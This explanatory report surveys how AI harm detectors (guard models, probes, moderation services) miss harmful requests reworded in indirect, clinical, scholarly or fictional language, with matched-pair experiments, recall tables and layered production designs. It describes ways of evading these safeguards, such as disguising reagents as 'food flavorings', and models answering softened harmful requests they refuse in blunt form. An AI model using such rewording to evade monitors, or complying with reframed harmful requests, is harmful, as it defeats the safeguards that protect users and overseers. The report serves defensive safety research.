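# Clinical, Academic and Fictional Wording as a Blind Spot in Harm Detection

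## How harm detectors work and what a change of wording can alter

A harm detector is an automatic system that labels text harmful or harmless. Companies that offer chatbots and other services built on large language models use harm detectors to block dangerous requests and to stop dangerous answers before a user reads them. Researchers use them to score safety tests. People can put the same dangerous content in many forms, such as a blunt demand, a clinical query, a passage of coursework, a legal question or a scene in a novel. A detector has a blind spot if it catches a smaller share of the harm in one of these forms than in plain wording. Someone with bad intentions could exploit the blind spot. A language model could also drift toward that form during training if the training rewards answers that the detector passes.

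### Four kinds of detector

A guard model is a language model trained to label requests or answers safe or unsafe. It can check the main model's input, its output, or both. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, explains that a guard on the input stops an attack early and saves the cost of running the main model, while a guard on the output catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Some guard models use a fixed list of harm categories. Others read a written content policy along with each text, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model.

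A moderation API is an online service that does similar work. The operator sends text to a vendor, which returns scores for fixed categories of harm. OpenAI's omni-moderation is an example, and it was the only detector in the comparison that Artificial Analysis could not run on its own machines.

An activation probe sits inside the main model. As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. Because the main model has computed them anyway, a probe costs very little. It can also score every token as the model writes and raise an alarm halfway through an answer, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out. The simplest version is the linear probe, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready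 Probes For Gemini*, use as a baseline. For a text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, its score is

σ( b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n )

Training fixes the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Because the probe averages over tokens, a short harmful passage in a long harmless text barely changes the mean. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts with probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens. Framing a request as a story or a literature review usually makes it longer, so length alone could change the output of a probe that averages.

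A safety judge is an automatic grader used in testing. It classifies a model's answers as harmful or not, so researchers can score thousands of test cases without reading them all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar grader. When the outside evaluator SecureBio tested the model's biology safeguards, a jury of models determined which evasive answers counted as refusals. A judge's mistakes distort the published figures people use to compare models and attacks, but they don't block any users.

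### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the detector flags the text. Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags (one minus recall is the false negative rate). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false positive rate.

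The invented counts below are for a detector that has scored 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 1,000) | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 1% | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 60 | 90% | 6% | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 98 | 200 | 98% | 20% | 0.49 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. At the threshold of 0.7 the detector flags 150 requests, 90 of them harmful, so precision is 60% and F1 is 0.72. Both precision and F1 depend on how common harm is in the test set. With the same detector, both would be lower in real traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer than the test set's one in eleven.

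AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Connecting the points in the table with straight lines gives a high AUROC of 0.95, yet a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 60,000 of them at a threshold of 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the wrongful blocks to 10,000, but the detector then misses four in five harmful requests. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it averages recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, while an operator can tolerate only very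 low ones.

Real detectors show the same mismatch. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined activations with outwardly observable signals had an AUROC of 0.957 on one set of cases, but under a 5% limit on false positives it caught only 64% of the harmful ones, short of the 80% the researchers had required in advance. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports attack families that an internal detector ranked well overall but hardly caught at a 5% threshold, with recall below 20% in some cases. In *TRUST* (2026), a study of breast cancer screening, the model with the lowest AUROC of five on one dataset could still safely dismiss the most scans. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) credits privacy research with the remedy. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attack could have high average accuracy yet identify nobody at a realistic threshold, and they urged researchers to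 report recall at a fixed, low false positive rate.

Whether rewording gets a harmful request past a detector depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a new phrasing lowers a harmful request's score from 0.92 to 0.85 in the example above. The detector still ranks the request above at least 94% of harmless ones, and AUROC would barely change. But at a threshold of 0.9, the request now gets through.

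### What a reframing changes

Register is the variety of language used in a particular setting, such as a clinic, a journal, a court or a novel. A nurse may note that a patient is "non-adherent to medication", while the patient's brother says, "He won't take his pills." The two statements report the same fact and differ mostly in vocabulary.

A reframed request often also differs in directness, or how plainly it states its aim. The brother can ask how to get him to take the pills, or he can ask what tends to make people in that position stop. He can also add a claimed purpose, such as saying the question is for a nursing course or a short story, which may be false. Vocabulary, directness and claimed purpose can vary independently. For example, a blunt demand can be full of technical terms, and a request in everyday words can be presented as fiction. If an experiment changes all three at once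 and finds lower recall, it shows that there is a blind spot but doesn't identify the cause.

The distinction also affects whether a lower score is a mistake. Technical vocabulary alone doesn't justify leniency, because it doesn't make a dangerous dose any safer. An indirect request may deserve a somewhat lower score, since it gives less evidence of intent and may call for a less specific answer. Claimed purpose is harder to judge, because content policies often explicitly give it weight. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for one family of guard models counts a sensitive topic as safe when the user raises it for education, news, fiction or prevention and does not seek to enable harm. A guard that follows this rule has to distinguish a student from someone who falsely claims to be one, usually from the text alone. Anthropic faces the same difficulty in cybersecurity, where it holds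 that legitimate and harmful versions of high-risk work differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

Ciphers and misspellings pose a different problem from clinical or scholarly wording, because they may leave the detector unable to read the content at all. *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests 15 guard models against such changes and finds that simple alterations of the input could evade most of them. When a detector misses harmful text in a clinical or scholarly register, it has misclassified content it could read.

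### The matched-pair test

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers run matched pairs of texts, which have the same harmful content but different wording, through the detector at the same threshold. Suppose that out of 100 pairs the detector flags 80 of the plain versions and 60 of the reworded ones. Recall has dropped by 20 percentage points. The flip rate, the share of correct verdicts that change when only the presentation changes, can be higher. If the detector misses 25 of those 80 texts after rewording but flags 5 that it had missed before, the flip rate is 25 out of 80, or 31%. A complete test also needs harmless texts in both wordings, because otherwise a detector that flagged every clinical sentence would seem to have no blind spot in clinical language.

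The first of the design's two weak points is that the rewrite may alter the harm. If the plain version is a request for instructions and the scholarly version is a request for a general overview, the scholarly version should score lower, and the experimenter has mistaken a correct score for a blind spot. Evidence from cruder disguises suggests that this worry is justified. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attacks that scatter a harmful question through other material or have the model answer in code words. Under some of these attacks, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74% to as low as 32%. A change of register is a much milder disguise, but researchers still have to show that the rewritten request remains dangerous.

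The labeller may also share the detector's bias. Researchers often have language models decide which texts are harmful, and if scholarly wording misleads both the labeller and the detector, the two agree and the miss never appears in the results. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) show how much a labeller can affect results in *Iris Content Guard*, a report on a guard model from the AI company Reflection. They tested several detectors on public benchmarks whose labels did not always fit Reflection's content policy, so they had two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, judge every item and removed an item when both models disagreed with its label. Both models were also among the detectors tested. The filter removed 891 of 5,582 requests, 792 of them labelled "harmful". DeepSeek's mean F1 on requests rose from 0.77 to 0.94, and GLM's from 0.78 to 0.94. Shieldstral, a small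 guard model, fell from first to sixth of the seven detectors, although its score rose from 0.82 to 0.87.

Many of those removals may well have been right, since the benchmarks followed other policies, and Ovalle and colleagues disclose the problem and publish both sets of results. But the same process would also have removed any harmful item that both models failed to recognise. With matched pairs, giving the reworded text the original's label assumes that the harm has not changed, while having a model label it afresh assumes that wording does not sway the model. Having people check a sample, preferably people who know the field, avoids relying on either assumption alone, but it is expensive. People and models also disagree fairly often. The jury of models that labelled part of Iris Content Guard's training data matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of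 answers.

### Guard models in late 2026

The same November 2026 report compares eight models at a fixed false positive rate. Ovalle and colleagues used 3,195 requests and 4,338 answers, all in English, and deliberately included grey-area requests, both harmful and harmless. For each model, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the safe items. If a model writes out a verdict, they used the probability it gave to "violating" as its score.

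| Model | F1 on requests, default setting | Recall on requests, 5% limit | Recall on answers, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 66.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 74.7% | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 46.6% | 31.0% |
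| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (mean of two modes) | 71.2% | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 73.5% | 40.4% | 65.7% |

DeepSeek nearly matches Iris Content Guard on F1 but catches far fewer harmful requests when it may flag at most 5% of safe ones. By default, it flags 8.6% of safe requests, so its threshold has to be raised to meet that limit. Because its scores cluster near 0 and 1, even a small increase stops it from flagging many harmful items along with the safe ones. At a 10% limit, its recall on requests is 87.3%. The other models that reason before they answer have a similar weakness, most visibly when classifying answers.

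Reflection built the winning model, the test set and the policy behind the labels. Its model learned that policy in training, whereas most of the others were given it in a prompt, so its lead deserves some caution. The overall miss rates are more informative. At the 5% limit, the seven outside models missed between 34% and 60% of harmful requests. But these figures average over every wording in the test set. A guard that caught 66% of the harm overall could have caught about two thirds of it in every register, or nearly all of it in plain language and very little elsewhere.

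### What AI laboratories run in production

The large laboratories combine several kinds of detector in layers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether the system blocks it. An earlier version of this design did well partly because the classifier read each answer together with the request. Attackers had persuaded the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless without the question. Anthropic reports that this earlier version refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic on an older model. That is a hundredth of the 5% limit in the Reflection test, although everyday traffic contains far fewer borderline cases than a test set built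 to include them.

OpenAI added activation classifiers, its name for probes, with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). When these classifiers flag content in higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, the answer pauses while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. A fast classifier also scans all conversations for biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics and passes those it flags to a "safety reasoner", which OpenAI describes as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model listed in two sizes in the table above. Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. In its experiments, Kramár and colleagues found that a probe worked best when paired with a language model. The probe decided the cases with clearly high or low scores and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of all cases, to the larger model.

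In a layered system, the first layer's task determines where a change of wording can cause a missed detection. OpenAI's fast classifier and Anthropic's cybersecurity probe sort by topic, so a scholarly request about a dangerous subject should still reach the second layer. Any blind spot would be in how that layer assesses harm. In the DeepMind experiments, the first-layer probe scored harm itself. If the wording pushed the score below the lower threshold, the probe's result would be final and the text would not go to the larger model.

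Operators can also compensate for a weak detector with a wide safety margin. Anthropic set the margin for Claude Fable 5 so that a cybersecurity request must look "very clearly safe" to avoid the classifier, and it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A less capable model answered users who asked about lab results or symptoms. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these biology diversions by about 85% in its tests. Such retraining can reduce false alarms without the loss of recall that a higher threshold brings. After the update, the classifier still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Academic wording should help an attacker little in those fields, because the classifier diverts honest researchers' questions too.

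## The same request worded indirectly, directly and bluntly

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) extended the matched-pair test to three versions of each text. Karne worded each of 647 harmful requests indirectly, directly and bluntly, then sent every version to seven harm detectors and a language model. The results show which requests the detectors missed and which of those the model would have answered.

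### Writing and checking the three versions

The requests came from three public test sets, Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Karne had a language model, Claude Opus 5, rate how direct each original was (Karne's term is explicitness). The model kept the original, word for word, as the version at that level and wrote the other two. An indirect version implies its aim. A direct version names the action in neutral words. A blunt version uses charged language and may also state a malicious motive, name the victim or mention that the act is illegal. Karne instructed the model to keep the goal, the targets and the amount of detail the same in all three versions.

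Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then both had to confirm that each new version asked for the same thing as the original. Their average rating of directness, on a scale of 1 to 10, also had to rise by at least two points from one level to the next. Karne excluded 67 of 714 candidates, 29 of them because the rewriting model refused them. Most of those 29 concerned biology, so the experiment offers little evidence about a field that AI companies screen especially strictly.

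Opus 5 both wrote and checked the versions, so the human check is important. Two annotators each read 100 sets of three versions. They judged the request unchanged in 97% and 100% of the sets, and picked the indirect version as least direct in 88% and 83%. But they put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of the sets, compared with 17% expected from guessing. They usually found the direct version blunter than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore much more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

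Four of the seven detectors were guard models. Two were activation probes on the language model that answered the requests, one linear and the other an "attention" probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The seventh, Latent Guard, scores a request by whether the model's activations at the end of it are more like the average for 100 harmful prompts or the average for 100 harmless ones. Karne set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept that threshold for all three wordings.

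### What the model answered and the detectors flagged

Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave usable harmful help. The model answered 340 of the 647 requests in indirect wording, 71 in direct wording and 12 in blunt wording. It refused 344 requests in their blunt version but answered them in a softer one, and for 284 of these it answered only the indirect version. The last column of the table counts how many of the 344 each detector missed in a wording that the model answered.

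| Detector | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Let through (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 261 |

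Every detector flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. The drop was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's guard model, but its figures are also the noisiest. Its scores cluster so close to 1 that the threshold is within a hundred-millionth of 1, and 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

When Karne set the detectors to flag 5% of harmless messages instead of 1%, WildGuard let through 80 of the 344 requests and Qwen3Guard 103. Llama Guard 3 still let through 294. The results also depended on which harmless messages Karne used to set the thresholds. With thresholds set to flag 1% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of conversations, WildGuard let through 258 and Qwen3Guard 330. Some softened requests got through at every setting Karne tried.

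The same happened with a different language model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the requests in indirect wording and 27 in blunt wording. It refused 470 requests in blunt wording but answered them in softer wording, and each of the four guard models let through between 195 and 422 of those.

### Is an indirect request a milder one?

In most cases, the softened request still obtained what the blunt one had asked for. Karne tested whether the rewriting had also made the requests milder, in which case the lower flag rates would be correct. The test graded each answer against the original request instead of the softened version. For 297 of the 344 requests, or 86%, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people also read samples of these answers beside the original requests. One judged 198 answers and rated all of them harmful, and the other rated 194 of 200 harmful.

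This is good evidence of what indirect requests can obtain, at least for someone willing to try several times, but weaker evidence of how a detector should score them. A blunt version may state a malicious motive, which a content policy can reasonably treat as a reason to flag it. The direct versions are a fairer comparison because the instructions for writing them ruled out stated malice. The guard models' largest drops come between direct and indirect wording. Llama Guard 3 fell from 94% on blunt wording to 77% on direct wording and 15% on indirect wording.

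Even in this comparison, the versions can differ in more than directness, because the instructions allowed an indirect version to use a hypothetical, a story or an innocent-sounding reason for asking. If a guard's policy gives weight to such claimed purposes, the guard could follow it correctly and still pass a request that leads to a harmful answer. The policy would then be as much at fault as the guard, although the user gets the same answer either way.

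### Recall on the requests that the model would answer

When a language model would refuse a request anyway, a detector that flags it adds little protection. Karne therefore calculated recall separately for the requests that the model answers and those that it refuses. Recall on answered requests is

flagged requests that the model answers / all requests that the model answers

This can change which detector looks better. In indirect wording, Gemma refused 307 requests and answered 340. The attention probe flagged about 218 (71%) of the refused requests and 75 (22%) of the answered ones. Qwen3Guard flagged about 169 (55%) and 88 (26%). The probe therefore has higher ordinary recall, at 45% against 40%. But Qwen3Guard caught about 13 more of the requests that would have produced a harmful answer, and the probe's lead came entirely from requests that Gemma refused anyway.

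The reversal is larger between the attention probe and gpt-oss-safeguard. The probe flagged 94% of all requests in direct wording and the guard flagged 74%, but of the 344 requests that softer wording unlocked, the probe missed 259 and the guard missed 153. Like the flag rate on direct wording, AUROC would have favoured the probe, at 0.92 on indirect requests compared with 0.86 for the guard.

At every level of directness, all seven detectors flagged a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered. For indirect requests, the ratio between the two shares ranged from 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 6.4 for Llama Guard 3, which flagged 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. Wording may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups contain different requests and Gemma may have answered the less serious ones. To check this, Karne sorted the requests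 into eight categories of harm. With the four guards' results pooled, the ratio ranged from 1.13 to 1.88 across the categories. Severity can still vary within a category, so the comparison of each request with its own rewrites remains the stronger evidence about wording.

Recall on answered requests also depends on both the detector and the model, so an operator who changes the model has to measure it again. With Qwen3-32B in place of Gemma, gpt-oss-safeguard's ratio on indirect requests was 1.0, meaning there was practically no gap. Gemma answered only 12 blunt requests, too few for a firm comparison.

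### Probes and stacked detectors

Both probes and Latent Guard had wider gaps between refused and answered requests than any guard model except Llama Guard 3, although reading the activations of the model that will answer might be expected to give them an advantage. Karne measured Latent Guard's scores in standard deviations above the average harmless message, with a flagging threshold of 2.1. Refused indirect requests averaged 3.1 and answered ones 1.2. The 344 requests scored an average of 3.8 lower in the wording that Gemma answered than in their blunt version. These scores suggest that detectors built on the internal signal of harm miss such requests because the signal weakens in the same cases in which the model becomes willing to help.

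Length may also contribute. The median indirect request had 46 tokens, compared with 20 for direct requests and 32 for blunt ones. Karne also tried a linear probe that averages over all the tokens of a request, which makes it sensitive to length. This probe let through 316 of the 344 requests, more than any other detector that read activations. But length cannot explain the whole pattern, because the detectors flagged blunt requests more often than direct ones even though the blunt requests were longer.

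Operators often stack detectors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Karne tested all 21 pairs, flagging a request if either detector did. With each detector set to flag 1% of harmless messages, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 of the 344 requests. But together they flagged 1.8% of harmless messages, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through only 116 at that rate. When Karne tightened both thresholds until the pair flagged no more than 1%, it let through 163, slightly more than the 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging the two scores reduced this to 133, but no other pair beat the best single detector this way. A stack of all seven let through 184.

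Most of the benefit of adding a second detector disappears because both detectors must flag fewer requests to keep false alarms down. Shared misses also contribute. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two detectors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. But even with independent errors, the best pair would have let through 149 requests, hardly fewer than a single detector.

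*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from Anthropic. On a fixed set of attacks, a probe and a separately trained classifier seemed to pick up different signals, and combining them could give more protection than either alone. These detectors used both the request and the answer, whereas Karne's used only the request. Harmful instructions in an answer may be easy to recognise however indirectly the user asked for them, so Karne's results don't show how many of the missed requests a detector could catch by checking the answer.

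### Moving a guard's activations toward bluntness

The three versions of a request differ in many words at once. To test the effect of directness more specifically, Karne altered the activations inside Qwen3Guard while leaving the text unchanged, a technique called activation steering. It worked as follows:

1. Karne ran the indirect and blunt versions of half the requests through the guard and recorded its activations at eight layers.
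2. At each layer, Karne subtracted the indirect activations from the blunt ones and averaged the differences. This gave a direction e, which points from indirect to blunt, and a typical distance s between the two.
3. Karne then gave the guard indirect requests from the other half, using only those that Gemma had answered. At the same eight layers, Karne added α × s × e to the activations of every token.
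4. The guard completed its calculation and produced a verdict. Karne repeated the test with different values of α, where α = 1 adds the average distance from indirect to blunt wording at each layer.

The table gives the share of requests that the guard flagged, along with three comparisons. In the first, Karne removed the part of e that lay along the guard's "harm direction", the average difference between its activations for harmful and harmless prompts. In the second, Karne calculated e from 450 harmless messages rewritten at the same three levels. The third used random directions of equal size.

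| α | Directness | Directness, harm part removed | Directness from harmless text | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random directions show that an arbitrary disturbance of this size does not make the guard flag more often. The most informative result is that the direction from harmless text raised the flag rate almost as much at full strength. None of the messages used for that direction were harmful, so it cannot contain a difference between more and less harmful requests.

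The experiment shows that changing the activations along this direction is enough to change the verdict. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this kind of evidence identifies a way to control a model, which is a weaker finding than identifying the mechanism the model normally uses. A steering direction may combine several concepts, and other directions may produce the same effect. Karne's direction probably includes directness along with whatever else usually separates the indirect versions from the blunt ones, such as claimed purposes and hypotheticals.

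The size of the push also matters. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested steering on two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical change between the corresponding natural activations, and they had little effect when scaled down to that size. Karne's pushes were much closer to natural changes, since even a fifth of the average distance more than doubled the flag rate.

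The pushes were somewhat larger than α suggests, however, because Karne pushed at eight layers at once. A change at one layer carries forward into the next, so the effects can add up. At α = 0.5 the guard's harm reading rose by 2.4 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 2.1 between the blunt versions of the 344 requests and the versions that Gemma answered. By that measure, a push the size of a normal wording change lies between α = 0.2 and α = 0.5, where the flag rate was between 57% and 91%. This is still a large effect, but reaching 100% took a stronger push than rewording normally produces.

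Two further tests would strengthen the causal argument. Karne steered only harmful requests, so the first test is to steer harmless ones. The guard rarely flags ordinary direct messages, so if adding the direction made it flag harmless text, the direction would be having an effect that direct wording does not. The second test is to subtract the direction from blunt requests, which Karne did not do, to see whether the guard depends on it to flag them. Karne describes the result, which comes from one guard and one intervention, as consistent with the other findings and not as proof of them. A different kind of intervention provides some support: fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on all three wordings greatly raised its recall on indirect requests.

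### Activation readings against the model's own refusals

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (October 2026), Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar treated a model's refusals as a harm detector and asked whether reading its activations catches any more harm than the refusals do. They used 15 open models and 38 activation-based detectors, including versions of Latent Guard and trained probes. Half of the detectors read the activations at the last token of the user's request. The other half read them at the last token before the reply begins, where they can already reflect what the model is about to do.

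The test set had 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, all reworded. Of the harmful prompts, 662 had surface changes such as slang, misspellings or technical terms, 750 added an argument that made the request seem legitimate, and 300 used tactics from known jailbreaks. The harmless prompts were either ordinary requests that used similar jailbreak tactics or everyday instructions with a few violent-sounding words.

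A model's refusals have no adjustable threshold, so Mishra and colleagues adjusted the detectors to match each model's refusal rate on harmless prompts. If a model refused 24 harmless prompts, for example, they set each detector to flag 24 as well, then counted the harmful prompts each detector caught. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts.

| Detector | Share of harmful prompts caught (median over 15 models) |
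|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of request, 2,000 training examples per class | 32% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Classifier using word frequencies only | 24% |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

At the end of the request, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did in 13 of the 15 models, and about as many as a classifier that only counts words and word pairs. Just before the reply, it beat the refusals in 12 models. To test whether this improvement came from an independent judgment of harm, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the prompt cannot match both decisions. Their statistic is 0 when the score is the same for every model and rises as each model's score follows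 its own decisions. It was 0.05 for Latent Guard at the end of the request, 0.42 for Latent Guard just before the reply, and 0.49 for the model's own probability of beginning with a refusal. All of the detectors that clearly outperformed the refusals had values of at least 0.25, so they were largely measuring the model's decision to refuse.

Some of their apparent gain came from the way the study counted refusals. It searched replies for stock phrases, so it missed refusals that were worded differently. An outside language model classed only 13 of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the phrase search had counted as answers as giving harmful help. Most of the rest were refusals, partial answers or sanitised answers. The "answered" prompts here are therefore a much looser group than Karne's, and better labels would raise the refusals' score.

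Mishra and colleagues think that Karne's explanation, in which directness drives both detection and refusal, fits the readings taken at the end of the request. For readings taken just before the reply, they see a simpler cause. The detector is reading the model's decision about whether to answer, so it misses any harmful request the model has decided to answer. Such a detector would be of little use to an operator who wants an independent check, but it could give early warning of a refusal using little compute.

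The study also suggests that Llama Guard 3's blind spot lies largely in its threshold. Wrapping harmful requests in a legitimising argument lowered its AUROC by at most 0.03. Yet of the requests that it flagged in plain wording, it flagged only 11% after the change, a flip rate of 89%. It still ranked most of the requests above harmless ones, but their scores had fallen below the threshold. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class and applied at the end of the request ranked these persuasive versions about as well as the originals, so the activations contain information about harm that survives this kind of reframing.

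### From indirect wording to clinical and scholarly language

Neither experiment tests clinical, scholarly or legal wording on its own. Karne's indirect versions could use euphemism, abstract phrasing, fiction or a pretext, and the results don't separate these. A request can be written in clinical or legal language without using any of them.

Karne's direct versions are the closer comparison to clinical notes and journal articles in one respect, because they name the action in neutral words. The guard models still flagged between 74% and 89% of them. This suggests that neutral wording alone lowers a guard's recall somewhat, and that recall falls much further when a text doesn't name its aim or gives an innocent reason for it. The size of the first effect is uncertain, because the annotators had trouble telling the direct versions from the blunt ones.

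In *SORRY-Bench*, the source of many of the October study's prompts, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) rewrote 440 unsafe instructions in 20 ways to see which changes made language models comply. They made a similar distinction, classing technical terms as a writing style, alongside slang and misspellings, and separate from persuasion techniques such as an appeal to logic. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, the median model refused 65% of harmful requests after changes of style but only 5% after persuasion. The 65% figure averages five styles, so technical terms alone could have had a larger or smaller effect.

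Fiction may make harm harder to detect in a way that indirect phrasing alone does not. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small guard model, lists elaborate stories separately from indirect phrasing among the harmful prompts that the model missed. It suggests that a long narrative dilutes the signs of harm, but it describes only individual failures and gives no rates.

If directness matters most, a request that plainly states its aim in dense medical vocabulary should be nearly as easy to detect as Karne's direct versions. A request framed as coursework that asks how such things are generally done should be much harder to detect.

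## Harmful requests in medical, legal and financial vocabulary

In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk. A guard model whose training data contained only the barber's meaning might pass a request for help hiding large haircuts, which would misstate what the assets are worth. For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a large test of such requests and trained a guard model of the same name to catch them.

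### A test set built from technical terms

The team started with about 766,000 page titles from Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories. They removed people, places and organisations, had the language model GPT-4o pick out terms that could appear in harmful instructions, and had three annotators vote on those that remained. This left 2,646 terms, of which 989 were financial, 1,012 medical and 645 legal.

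GPT-4o then wrote harmful requests about each term, using a Wikipedia summary as background and following instructions to include as much specialist vocabulary as possible. It also used Wikipedia articles to write harmless requests in the same kind of vocabulary, so a detector can't do well on the test just by treating technical terms as suspicious or innocent.

Three other models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max) sorted each request into one of 13 categories of harm or marked it harmless. Choi and colleagues kept a request only if at least two models chose the same category. They also dropped any request whose label contradicted its intent, such as one that GPT-4o had written to be harmful but the models labelled harmless. This removes failed attempts at writing harmful requests, but it also removes harmful requests that the labelling models failed to recognise, as does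 the filter in the Iris Content Guard tests.

After removing near-duplicates, the team had 22,182 specialist requests. They set aside 2,275 for testing (964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal) and trained ExpGuard on the rest, along with general safety data.

### Scores by field

The table shows F1 on requests, scaled from 0 to 100. The last column shows recall, averaged over the three fields, with the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless requests. Choi and colleagues do not report this recall for the online services.

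| Detector | Financial | Medical | Legal | All | Recall, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | – |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | – |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 14.1 | – |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 54.8% |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 66.3 | 41.2 | 65.9 | 59.3 | 71.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 50.6% |
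| Llama Guard 2 | 78.7 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 35.3% |
| Aegis-Guard (strict version) | 84.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 | 82.9 | 75.4% |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 78.2% |
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 91.3% |

The guard models that ExpGuard competes with date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

F1 makes some of these detectors look better than they are. Slightly more than half of the specialist requests are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 70, close to that of Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 2 has a higher F1, but it flagged a quarter of the harmless requests by default, and at the 5% limit it caught only about a third of the harmful ones. The first Llama Guard, by contrast, has such a high default threshold that it missed 59% of the harmful requests and flagged only 1.4% of the harmless ones, but at the 5% limit it outperformed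 both of its successors.

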